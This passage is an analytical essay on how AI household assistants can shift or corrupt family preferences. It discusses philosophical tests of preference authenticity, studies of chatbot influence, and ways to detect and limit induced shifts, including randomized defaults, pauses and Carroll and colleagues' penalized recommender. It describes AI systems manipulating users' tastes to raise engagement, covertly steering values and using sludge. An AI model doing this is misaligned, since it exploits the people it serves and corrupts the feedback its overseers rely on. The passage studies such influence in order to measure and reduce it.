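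Signal corruption covers two failures. In a misreport, the signal is wrong about what people want now, as when the parents accept a delivery because they are too tired to think and the assistant records that they like it. In a compromised preference, the signal is accurate, but the assistant produced the preference in a way that stops it from being a fair guide. Every compromised preference is an induced shift, but many induced shifts are welcome.

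The two failures need different remedies. A researcher who asks the parents about dinner on a quiet Sunday may learn that they never much liked the takeaways. But if the parents have really come to prefer delivery, their answers will only confirm what the log shows.

People sometimes misreport their preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with an assistant. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons in every session and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some seemed to be simplifying their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others' answers varied more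 or less at random, perhaps because their attention lapsed.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change in preference that comes from experience and reflection but ignore one that comes from fatigue. They also find that choices alone are poor evidence of which kind of change has occurred. Answers about dinner may be steadier than answers about allocating kidneys, because people choose dinners far more often. Still, a developer who gets different answers from a parent in June and July can't assume that the parent's preferences have changed, let alone that the assistant changed them.

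"Misreport" and "compromised preference" are working terms, and neither exactly matches an established one. A misreport resembles the noise that Keswani and colleagues describe, but it also includes consistent errors, such as attributing one person's requests to another. A compromised preference overlaps with what philosophers call an adaptive preference, which people form in response to their options, whether or not anyone is influencing them. It also overlaps with manipulation, but that word suggests exploitation, and a developer could compromise a preference with an innocently chosen default.

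Preferences can be compromised because there are two ways to satisfy them. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that one can change the world to fit what people want, or change what they want to fit the world. As in the dinner equations, a good fit doesn't show which has happened.

### Five tests and their premises

Writers have suggested several ways to tell whether a changed preference still deserves its usual weight. Each relies on a plausible assumption about people and a more doubtful one about preferences.

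| Test | Premise about people | Premise about preferences | A changed preference is a fair guide only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | What people want matters because it is their own | A preference is somebody's own only if it began with them | the change did not come from outside |
| Endorsement | People can judge their own wants | Their judgement settles which wants are really theirs | they would accept the change on reflection |
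| Information | People can be wrong about what they would like | Better information makes a preference more reliable | they learned something true that explains it |
| Reversibility | People should stay in control of their lives | They stay in control of any preference they can drop | they could easily go back |
| Profit | People who gain from changing others may neglect their interests | Such neglect makes the new preference unreliable | the influencer did not gain |

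### Origins and hidden causes

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, concerns the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the fable to criticize utilitarianism, which judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him. A developer who drops a recipe feature because families no longer ask for recipes makes the same mistake.

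According to Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Elster objects to such a change partly because its source is not in the person. Elster has no similar objection to people who knowingly train themselves to want what they can have, which he calls character planning.

Used alone, the origin test rules out far too many preferences, since most tastes owe something to other people. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. Now an adult and free of her parents, she loves the game for the exercise, the competition and her own skill. Her preference began in exploitation, but stopping her from playing would still harm her.

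People can condemn what Amy's parents did and still respect what Amy wants. Similarly, a developer could serve a preference that an assistant produced without rewarding the assistant for producing it.

Colburn offers a narrower test. An influence is covert if it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. In one example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. Anyone who learns about the frames must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or see the desire as an unwanted craving. Colburn does not object to unconscious causes in general, because people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy.

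The delivery default is not clearly covert in this sense, since the parents could know that they order because the assistant suggests delivery first and one word is enough, and still carry on ordering. It would be different if they thought they ordered because the restaurants were good, then realised that they would have said yes to anything. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. An assistant that openly nagged the family every ten minutes would not be influencing them covertly, but it would still seem to be doing something wrong.

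### Endorsement on reflection

Amy would pass the endorsement test easily. The test draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy, in which people reflect on their desires and accept or try to change them. Colburn's version requires only that they would judge the thing valuable if they thought about it.

Colburn cites a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman was brought up to obey her husband, but she strongly wants not to wash the dishes. On reflection she sides with obedience and wants to be rid of such disobedient desires, yet her reluctance seems much more her own. Whatever shaped her desires also shaped the standards by which she judges them.

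An assistant could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If it spends a year describing takeaways as a clever way to make time for the children, the parents may judge their habit by a standard the assistant supplied. Colburn therefore requires people's reflection to be independent too, meaning that covert influences must not have shaped it. This deals with the problem in principle, but somebody has to investigate where the parents' values, as well as their tastes, came from.

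The criteria that Sharma and colleagues used to label conversations with Claude have the same weakness. They count a changed view as genuine moral learning if the user thoughtfully considers the AI's perspective and feels that the new view represents their own values. They also distinguish people who regret an action because it turned out badly from people who regret adopting the AI's values. These distinctions are sensible, but they fail for somebody who has absorbed the AI's values completely, because that person would feel that the values were authentic and would have no regrets to report.

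### Information, reversal and profit

*Preference Discovery* illustrates the appeal of the information test with an example. One of its authors had never eaten celeriac, a root vegetable, and assumed that it tasted bad, then tried it and liked it. The old preference was a mistake, and a system that protected it would have kept the author from a food they enjoy.

True information can mislead when someone leaves out relevant facts. Suppose the assistant accurately reports each evening that delivery takes 25 minutes and that the restaurant has excellent reviews, but never mentions that the family has the ingredients for a ten-minute omelette. The parents know more than before but may make a worse choice.

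The information test also rejects some changes that seem acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation in someone's life without becoming better informed or more rational. For example, a parent who slowly goes off spicy food hasn't found an error in the old taste. The test is also hard to apply in practice. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to the objection that nobody can feasibly reconstruct what people would want if they were better informed. An assistant that tried would have to guess, and its maker might benefit from some guesses more than others.

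The reversibility test works poorly for cases like the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Breakey observes that people who can't have something often come to dislike it by dwelling on its faults, but readily admit they wanted it all along if it becomes available. This dislike is easy to reverse, yet it is the standard example of a preference that others shouldn't take at face value. Conversely, a child who has learned to love reading can't easily go back to not caring about books, but hardly anyone would consider that a harm.

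Amy's case counts against the profit test, because her parents hoped to get rich. So does that of any good piano teacher who earns more when pupils come to love playing. People who gain nothing from changing someone's preferences can also do harm, as when a friend introduces somebody to smoking. Profit is a reason to look more closely, especially at an assistant whose maker earns money from the family's purchases, but it can't settle whether a changed preference is a fair guide.

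### Preferences about changing

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They don't draw a sharp line between the last two, and they call for a new research field to study such questions. In the meantime, they suggest paying attention to what people want their wants to be, which researchers call meta-preferences. For example, a parent might wish they enjoyed cooking. People also have preferences about how they change. The same parent might welcome cooking lessons but object if the assistant secretly hid every restaurant from its search results.

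On this approach, what is permissible depends partly on the person. Many theorists treat people's calm, well-informed preferences as their true ones, but Franklin and colleagues point out that this view is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. A family might feel more like itself ordering pizza on a Friday night than drawing up a meal plan on Sunday. A weak meta-preference also shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so a parent who vaguely wishes to like salad but strongly prefers chips may still be entitled to chips.

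In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many said they wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The other 82% did not necessarily approve of such influence, since people can have many reasons for not objecting.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on how the assistant behaves. They would align a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of good assistance that society would have to agree on. The assistant would admit uncertainty about what people want and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would let people's values develop through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

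This fits the way people judge human helpers. A cook who works for a family for ten years will change what the family likes to eat. If the family later wondered whether the cook had treated it well, it would consider how the cook had behaved, not just how its tastes had changed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to support only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, so it would still need a way to recognise them.

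### Kanwal and Tran's five conditions

Kanwal and Tran set out more detailed conditions. They evaluate the whole path of a person's preferences over time and would let an AI system pursue that person's wellbeing only within certain limits.

The first condition, inner coherence, limits conflict among a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values. The developer scores this conflict at each step and keeps the total below a chosen tolerance. An assistant that tempts the parents with takeaways while they still think of themselves as a family that cooks would raise the score. Unfortunately, it could also lower the score by persuading them to stop caring about cooking.

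Reflective endorsement requires that people, looking back at the end, not be too dissatisfied with what has happened. Because they judge by their final preferences, a family may approve of whatever changed its preferences. The final-reward objective has the same weakness.

Bounded influence compares people's expected preferences with the assistant to those they would have under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the condition requires:

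Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is the limit on total influence, and δ is the limit on influence at any one time. Suppose the invented family's liking for cooking would stay at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the baseline, but falls by 0.02 a week with the assistant. After ten weeks, the gap is 0.20 and the weekly gaps add up to 1.10. If B is 1 and δ is 0.25, the assistant has exceeded the total limit, even though it stayed within the limit for each week.

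Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits only the size of the gap, so a sudden jump of 0.20 would also satisfy it. The total keeps growing for as long as a change lasts, so even a small, permanent and welcome change, such as a child coming to like spinach, will eventually push it past any fixed B.

The result also depends on the baseline, which does not have to be a home without an assistant. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction or discrimination, because people may need help to change.

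Epistemic integrity means that the assistant should not be expected to worsen people's factual errors about anything that shapes their preferences. If the parents think a half-hour curry takes an hour, the assistant must not lead them to believe it takes two. The condition covers only facts, not moral disagreements. It might not rule out the assistant that mentions delivery times but never the omelette, because that omission can leave the parents' existing errors unchanged.

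The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, requires an assistant to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. For instance, it might still offer recipes to a family that has mostly stopped cooking. Kanwal and Tran describe this condition in words, without a formula.

Together, these conditions work better than any single test. An assistant that talked the parents out of caring about cooking might improve their inner coherence, but it would probably exceed the limit on influence. But to apply the conditions, developers would have to choose the tolerances and the baseline, and estimate preferences they can't observe directly. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch of the problem, which they have not tested on people.

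### Why old preferences can be a poor guide

A critic could object that what people live with has always shaped who they become. A spouse, a neighbourhood or a piano changes what somebody wants, usually without their consent.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people so much that they can't know beforehand what the experience will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Their earlier preferences are then a weak basis for judging their later lives. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew examined in 2019 how to weigh the preferences of past, present and future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite both in discussing how hard it is to combine one person's preferences over time.

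The dinner example shows why the weights matter. Suppose one parent would have scored an evening of cooking at 10 and a delivery at 2 last year. The parent scores both at 6 today, and next year will score cooking at 7 and delivery at 9. If all three years count equally, cooking wins by 23 to 17. If last year no longer counts, delivery wins by 15 to 13. An assistant that can influence next year's scores could also influence which option wins.

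Breakey argues for adapting to circumstances, as the Stoics and Epicureans did. People who stop wanting what they can't get avoid disappointment and worry, and can put their effort into things within reach. They also depend less on whoever can grant or refuse their wishes. A parent who once wanted to cook every night and has made peace with three nights a week may be happier and wiser than before. An assistant that kept bringing up the original plan would only make that parent feel guilty.

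This is a strong objection to treating old preferences as automatically more authentic, but it doesn't mean all influence is equal. A spouse has to live with the person they have changed, whereas an assistant's maker can profit from the change and may be influencing millions of other homes in the same way.

Breakey also argues that an adapted preference gives others good reasons for how to treat the person who holds it, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities other people should have. The parent's acceptance of three nights a week made sense in that parent's circumstances, but it is no evidence of what would suit the teenager. The preference can therefore be a fair guide to tonight's suggestion without being a fair guide to what a developer should offer everyone else.

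### Learning to like a new food

Suppose the assistant suggests dal, a lentil dish, once a week, and the family starts asking for it after trying it five times. The idea came from the assistant, but the family knows why it tried dal, has tasted it and can stop at any time. So its requests are fair evidence of what it wants, even if the assistant's maker earned a little money from the lentils.

*Preference Discovery* would say the family found out what it already liked, while Kanwal and Tran would say it constructed the preference through experience. For the assistant, the distinction matters little as long as the family is glad of the change. The early evidence is more doubtful, because the family may have accepted the first suggestions out of politeness or curiosity. The later requests would also be less convincing if the assistant had stopped mentioning other dishes the family enjoyed.

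### Giving up on a failed request

The parent who asked three times for a curry recipe and then gave up is harder to interpret. They may still want spoken recipes but see no point in asking, in which case their silence is a misreport of what they want. Breakey describes an extreme form of this, learned helplessness, in which people conclude that nothing they do will improve their situation.

The parent may instead have lost interest and be content to read recipes on a phone. That would be a real and reasonable change, though it depends on a belief about what the assistant can do, which an upgrade could make false. Or the parent may have decided that spoken recipes are no use to anybody. Breakey would compare this to the fox's mistake, since the parent has gone from "I couldn't get this" to "this isn't worth having".

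In all three cases, the assistant can reasonably stop its daily recipe suggestions. But the parent's silence is not a good reason for the developer to remove recipes for other families.

### Buying more after easy reordering

Suppose the assistant offers to reorder whatever the family buys regularly, and six months later the family is buying twice as many biscuits. Franklin and colleagues discuss a distinction from behavioural science between nudges, which make it easier for people to do what is good for them, and sludge, which serves the influencer's interests, often by making something slow or needlessly complicated. Letting the family reorder nappies with one word is probably a nudge. If they can reorder biscuits with one word but need five steps to cancel them, that looks more like sludge.

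Some of the increase may not reflect what the family wants, because biscuits that arrive when nobody remembered to cancel are poor evidence of appetite. But with a full cupboard, the family may also get used to eating more and come to want biscuits it would not have missed before. The family has learned nothing new about the biscuits, and the seller profits from the change, so there is good reason to ask whether the parents endorse it.

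Their answer would mean most if they could see how much they bought before and after, and if cancelling were as easy as ordering. If they looked at the totals and kept the order, the assistant should accept their decision, even if a nutritionist would disagree. If they were dismayed, the assistant should not treat the extra purchases as a reason to suggest more biscuits.

### A child who grows up with the assistant

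Suppose the assistant has chosen most of the six-year-old's music since the child was two. The child has no earlier taste to return to, so the reversibility test is little help. The child also can't judge these songs by standards that formed independently of them, and the parents have no uninfluenced child to use as a comparison. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and other institutions deliberately try to develop values such as fairness and self-control.

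A better comparison, based on their suggestion of a human tutor, is with a conscientious adult who chose the child's music. That adult would introduce many kinds of music, notice what the child enjoyed, and have no reason to favour the songs that kept the child listening longest. If the assistant offered a much narrower range than this adult would, or chose songs mainly to prolong listening, the child's requests would be weak evidence that it had chosen well.

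The parents' permission only partly answers the concern. Colburn mentions people who ask somebody else to change their preferences covertly. They have made the important decision openly, even though the method is hidden. A parent who asks the assistant to steer the child quietly towards classical music makes that decision for somebody who doesn't know about it. Parents make such decisions all the time, and many of their children are later grateful, but the child has not approved the change.

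If the child still loves the songs at sixteen, the assistant should play them, for the same reason Amy should be free to play tennis. But the developer should be much more hesitant to treat that love as proof that the assistant chose well, because a small child might have become just as devoted to almost any songs the assistant played so often.

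## How corruption of the signal could be detected and limited

A developer could not tell from a sixteen-year-old's playlist or a family's dinners how much the assistant had shaped them. Measuring that influence requires comparing the family's choices with its earlier ones, or with those of similar families whose assistants behaved differently. A product's ordinary records rarely allow either comparison.

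### What ordinary records leave out

Suppose two families each order delivery on four evenings out of five, rate their dinners nine out of ten and accept nearly everything their assistants suggest. One family has always eaten like this, while the other cooked every night until its assistant began suggesting delivery first. Their logs for the past three months look the same, and a developer would count both assistants as successes.

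Older logs would show the second family's orders rising, but orders also rise when a parent changes jobs. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) distinguishes three groups of metrics. The first describes patterns in people's ratings, the second measures what the recommendation algorithm causes, and the third measures how a user's recommendations would have changed if the user had behaved differently. An auditor can calculate the first group directly from logs. The other two require an experiment or assumptions about how the data were generated, and people's initial preferences are unobserved.

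Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort people's beliefs or choices became more common in the feedback Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell why. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone's values over time.

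Satisfaction can rise even when the service stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's started each day with no information about them. All three groups' ratings of their chatbot's competence and usefulness rose at similar rates over the five days. The topic changed daily, so the later topics may have suited the chatbots better. But a developer who had tested only the version with a memory could easily have attributed the rise to the memory.

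Ratings also depend on what people wanted beforehand. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, but the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Among those assigned the AI, people who had chosen it found it more empathic and enjoyable than people who had chosen a human. The AI's replies scored as equally empathic for both groups in an automated analysis. Because people made their own choices, the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, an assistant that made a family fonder of AI might get better ratings for the same service.

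A small alignment gap is not reassuring either, because in the model of mutual adaptation the long-run gap does not depend on how strongly the assistant influences the family.

### Recording preferences before installation

Before the assistant arrives, researchers could ask each family member how often they would like to cook, what they like to eat and which of their habits they would like to change. Repeating the questions a year later would show how much the answers have changed. The first answers would also be evidence of what the quieter members wanted before one parent began answering for everybody.

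The answers won't show why anything changed, since a child's preferences change between the ages of six and seven with or without an assistant. In another part of their research, a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked people before and after whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Taken alone, those changes could have resulted from a month of news about AI.

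But the researchers had randomly assigned what people discussed with ChatGPT each day. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those given personal topics and 9.5 points among those free to talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal topics. All three groups lived through the same month, so the subject of the conversations is a much better explanation than the news. Every group used the chatbot, so we can't tell how the share would have changed without it.

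The wording of the questions has to stay the same from one survey to the next. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week study whose first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the particular chatbot each person was using. Because the two questions measured different things, the researchers left the first answers out of one of their main analyses. A household study would have the same problem if it asked parents in January whether they liked cooking and in June whether they liked cooking with the assistant's recipes.

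Many homes already have a voice assistant, so the best available baseline for comparing their preferences is the day before a major upgrade. Some preferences don't exist yet at that stage. For example, few people know how often they want an assistant to speak up until they have lived with one that does. A family that has told a researcher it means to cook every night may also try harder to do so, which would make the assistant look less influential than it is.

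### Assigning homes to different defaults

The most direct way to test the delivery default is to vary it at random. Every evening, the assistant suggests delivery first in one group of homes and a meal the family could cook in another. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them after a year is probably due to the default.

Researchers have to assign whole homes to a default order of suggestions, since a family eats the same dinner and hears the same suggestions. They also need to keep each home's order fixed for months. Changing it at random every evening would show how much the order affects that night's dinner, but not whether a year of one order changes what a family wants.

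If families whose assistant suggests delivery first order more of it than the others, that would show only that behaviour differs while the defaults differ. To find out whether preferences have changed, researchers could end the trial with a month in which every home gets the same suggestions in a shuffled order. If the families who spent a year with delivery first still order more, the default has had a lasting effect, which could be a habit, a new taste or a lack of groceries at home.

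The versions must also differ only in what the researchers want to test. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, although the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet. The researchers think its instructions on how to personalise replies may explain the difference. Similarly, if the cooking version of a household assistant also talked more, researchers could not separate the effect of its suggestions from that of the extra talking.

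Random assignment measures an average effect, which can conceal opposite changes in different homes. It also compares only one default with another. To measure the effect of having an assistant at all, researchers would need to compare homes that have one with families willing to wait a year for theirs.

### Pausing the assistant

Suppose the assistant stops suggesting dinners for six weeks, but the parents can still order through the delivery apps on their phones. How quickly the family returns to its earlier habits is a clue to why it had been ordering delivery.

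| What the family does during the pause | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to cooking within days | It had been taking the convenient option, or had narrowed its requests to what the assistant did well | The pause is a novelty that will wear off |
| Returns over several weeks | Habit | The parents need time to restock the kitchen and remember recipes |
| Still orders delivery at the end | A changed taste, or something the family learned | The pause was too short, or the family's circumstances have changed |

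Several of these can happen in one home. In the phone trial described earlier, about two-thirds of the fall in use disappeared once researchers stopped paying people to cut down, and the rest faded more slowly, as a habit would. A single measurement after six weeks would not have shown this difference, so researchers should count dinners every week.

Lasting change is the hardest result to interpret. The family may have discovered an excellent Vietnamese restaurant, or it may have grown used to salty food and lost interest in cooking, and its orders would look the same either way. Only questions about endorsement can distinguish the two cases, such as whether the parents are glad of the change now that they know the assistant always suggested delivery first. Their answers are weaker evidence if the assistant has also shaped the standards they judge by.

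A pause can coincide with something else, such as the school holidays. Researchers can allow for this by pausing the assistant in a random half of the homes in March and in the other half in May, so that each half serves as a comparison for the other. They should also pause as few functions as possible. An older person may depend on the same device for medication reminders or to call for help after a fall, and researchers studying dinner suggestions don't need to switch those off.

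### Asking outside the assistant and visiting the home

A busy parent may tell the assistant that dinner was good just to end the conversation, and the company chooses how and when the question is asked. An independent researcher who phones on a Sunday can ask a longer question and speak to each person separately. Researchers could also offer every adult a choice between a $30 grocery voucher and a $30 restaurant voucher, which would reveal a preference without the assistant setting a default.

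These questions are good at finding misreports but weaker where people haven't noticed their own behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, all three groups described their conversations as similarly intimate, but in the transcripts, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot had a memory. The difference was small and came from an exploratory analysis, but researchers using only the survey would have missed it.

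Home visits can reveal wishes that logs and questionnaires would miss. A visitor may notice a recipe book propped open beside the speaker, or learn that a teenager has stopped making requests because a parent always overrules them. Visits make sense before installation, again in the first few weeks, and then once or twice a year, with what people describe compared against transcripts of their commands. Researchers discovered through return visits that some Nest owners didn't know what schedule their thermostat was following.

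Families may behave better than usual in front of a visitor, and each visit takes hours. A study of twenty homes can suggest what might be going wrong, but it is too small to measure how often that happens or to separate the assistant's influence from everything else that happens in a year. Home visits are most useful before a large trial, when researchers are deciding what to ask.

### How many homes a trial needs

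A trial needs more homes to tell a smaller effect apart from chance. Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If families rate how much they like cooking from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 5 points is a d of 0.2.

Suppose a trial assigns homes at random to two equal groups and records one score per home. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, known as power, of detecting one that does. The number of homes needed in each group is then:

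n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect a quarter of the size requires 16 times as many homes.

| Effect (d) | Difference on the 100-point scale | Homes needed per group | Homes to recruit per group if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 points | 392 | 490 |
| 0.12 | 3 points | 1,089 | 1,362 |
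| 0.05 | 1.25 points | 6,272 | 7,840 |

Small effects are hard to detect. Shi and colleagues found a change of d = 0.12 over 28 days, although that compares the same people before and after rather than two groups. The covert political arguments in the eight-week trial moved opinions by only 0.034, and a study would need more than 13,500 homes per group to detect an effect that small.

Recording preferences before installation reduces the number of homes needed. If families' scores at the start have a correlation of 0.7 with their scores at the end, adjusting for the starting scores roughly halves that number, from 392 to about 200. Interviewing several people in each home also helps, but it provides less information than the same number of interviews in separate homes, because people who live together tend to give similar answers.

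Testing many outcomes has the opposite effect, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each of their three groups to detect an effect of 0.3, with at least 90% power and a correction for testing several outcomes. They ended up with 992 people, about 330 per group.

They paid participants $20 an hour. At that rate, four one-hour interviews with two adults would cost $160 per home, or about $125,000 for the smallest trial in the table and $2 million for the largest, before paying any interviewers. A large company could easily reach these sample sizes for much less by varying a default across millions of homes. It would still have to interview some families, because its logs would record only what they did.

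### Dropout and consent

Recruiting extra homes restores the sample size but does not correct any bias in who leaves. Suppose a trial has two groups of 100 homes, and the assistant suggests delivery by default in only one of them. In each group, 40 families prefer delivery and 60 prefer cooking. The default does not change what anyone wants, but 20 of the families who prefer cooking quit because the suggestions annoy them. Of the 80 families left in that group, 40 prefer delivery, which is 50%, compared with 40% in the other group. This 10-point difference looks like an effect of the default on preferences, but it comes entirely from which families quit.

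Losing this many participants is common in longer studies. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people in their 28-day study and analysed 981. Some had withdrawn, and the researchers excluded others for missing surveys or daily tasks, or for using the chatbot too little. The remaining groups already differed in the first survey, when 31.6% of people with personal topics chose AI, compared with 20.2% of people with impersonal ones. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap if the groups were about the same size, and uneven losses could partly explain it. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, which accounts for this difference but not for others they did not measure.

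Only about 10% of participants dropped out of Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, at similar rates in all three groups. A year-long household trial is likely to lose more. Researchers should therefore count families who unplug the assistant in the group to which they were first assigned, and keep interviewing them, because their reasons for unplugging it may be the most useful evidence in the study.

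Consent is more complicated in a home than in a trial of individuals, because a parent who signs up also exposes any partner and children to the experiment. Each adult should agree separately and in private. Children need an explanation they can follow, and researchers should take a child's refusal seriously even if the parents want to take part. Paying the family only if everyone agrees will put pressure on the last person to decide, so it is better to pay people for the time they spend considering whether to join.

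Researchers can't tell families exactly which default they have without affecting the result. They can say in advance that assistants in the study order their suggestions in different ways, then give the details at the end. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which version they had used, and offered to delete their data permanently. One person's data are harder to remove from a shared assistant, because a summary such as "the family likes Thai food" may rest partly on that person's orders. Researchers would need to keep each member's records separate from the start.

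Requiring everyone's agreement also biases the findings. If a teenager dislikes the assistant and refuses to take part, the whole household is excluded, so the trial will over-represent families who like their assistant and, perhaps, families who get along with each other.

### Estimating shifts before release

All these tests begin after a family has been exposed to the assistant. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before anyone uses a new system, how it would change people's preferences.

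One method trains a neural network to estimate each person's current preferences from records of what earlier recommender systems offered and what the person picked. It assumes a formula that links preferences to choices, similar to Boltzmann rationality. Because nobody can observe the preferences directly, the network learns by predicting the next pick.

To test a new system, the researchers let it make an offer to a simulated copy of a real user. The network predicts what the user would pick, adds that choice to the user's history, and estimates the user's preferences again. Repeating this many times forecasts how those preferences would develop. The forecast is more reliable if the old records come from several different systems, because a network trained only on records from delivery-first assistants has little basis for predicting how a recipe-first one would affect preferences.

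The researchers then need a standard for judging the forecast. They don't try to define a bad change. They choose a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and flag any system whose effects are far from them. One safe shift is no change at all from a person's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the system made random offers, which they use as an approximation to having no system. They measure distance from a safe shift like this:

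D = Σ E[value of the pick by the preferences the system produces − value of the same pick by the safe preferences]

For example, suppose the family would rate each of ten takeaways at 8 after a year with the assistant, but at 3 by the preferences it would have had under the safe shift. The distance is 5 for each meal and 50 in total. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but the family may simply have discovered something good.

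The researchers tested the method on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. These people chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a system could earn more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. They compared a short-horizon system, which optimized only its next pick, with a long-horizon one that planned ahead. They also trained a long-horizon system with a penalty for moving people away from the safe shifts. They scored each system's picks against people's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if offers were random.

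| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random offers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A developer who measured only engagement (the first column) would choose the long-horizon system. But its total was 35% worse than the short-horizon system's, which was 40% worse than the penalised system's. Planning only one step ahead did not make the short-horizon system harmless, because it also shifted people's preferences, though less strongly.

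The researchers trained the penalised system to maximise the same three scores that make up the total, so its high total is less impressive than it looks. The result shows that a system can learn to avoid large shifts when its developer penalises them, but not that people would be better off. The penalty also reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but the penalised system's engagement score was about 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon system.

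Those figures come from evaluations that used the simulated people's real preferences. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, as a developer would have to, the long-horizon system's total rose from 6.33 to 8.91 and the penalised system's fell from 16.05 to 14.87. The ranking stayed the same, but the estimates made the more manipulative system look better than it was. A developer might therefore correctly identify the safer of two systems but could still be badly misled about whether either was safe enough.

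Real families would be harder to predict than simulated users. The researchers designed the simulation so that the system would gain by changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that real preferences depend on much more than what a system offers. The choice formula is a particular problem at home, because if parents say yes to delivery when they are tired, the network may infer that they have come to like it. When the researchers used a wrong formula, the estimates remained fairly accurate. A worse formula also made the network worse at predicting choices, which developers could check with real data.

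A baseline of random suggestions is also biased, because it favours whichever kind of option is most numerous. If an assistant can choose from 200 takeaways and ten recipes, random suggestions will nearly always be takeaways. In their later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by using a system that does nothing as the baseline. That baseline is harder to find in the records of a product that is always active.

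### Varying suggestions and letting memories expire

Even without a perfect test, developers can reduce the risk. A simple way is to have the assistant vary what it suggests, so that a recipe sometimes comes before delivery and an unfamiliar dish sometimes replaces a favourite. This keeps other options in view and produces better evidence. If the family chooses delivery just as often when it comes second, the developer can be more confident that the family wants it.

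Some random suggestions will be worse than the assistant's usual ones. If the family accepts 80% of the usual suggestions but only 40% of random ones, making one suggestion in ten random lowers overall acceptance to 76%. Most families could tolerate that for dinners, but the assistant should never experiment with allergies or medicines. The evidence that variety protects preferences comes mainly from mathematical models and simulations, and no trial has measured the effect in homes.

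Another option is to let stored preferences expire, so that "likes delivery on weekdays" disappears after six months unless somebody confirms it. A simulation by Tomašev and colleagues provides some theoretical support. When they weakened the assistant's influence whenever people's values stopped fitting their circumstances, people adapted faster. But if the user model stayed out of date, it pulled people back toward their old values once the influence recovered. Updating the user model quickly at the same time largely prevented this. A real assistant couldn't copy the method exactly, because it has no direct way to know what would suit a family's circumstances, but expiry dates are a cruder way to stop an old user model from pulling people back.

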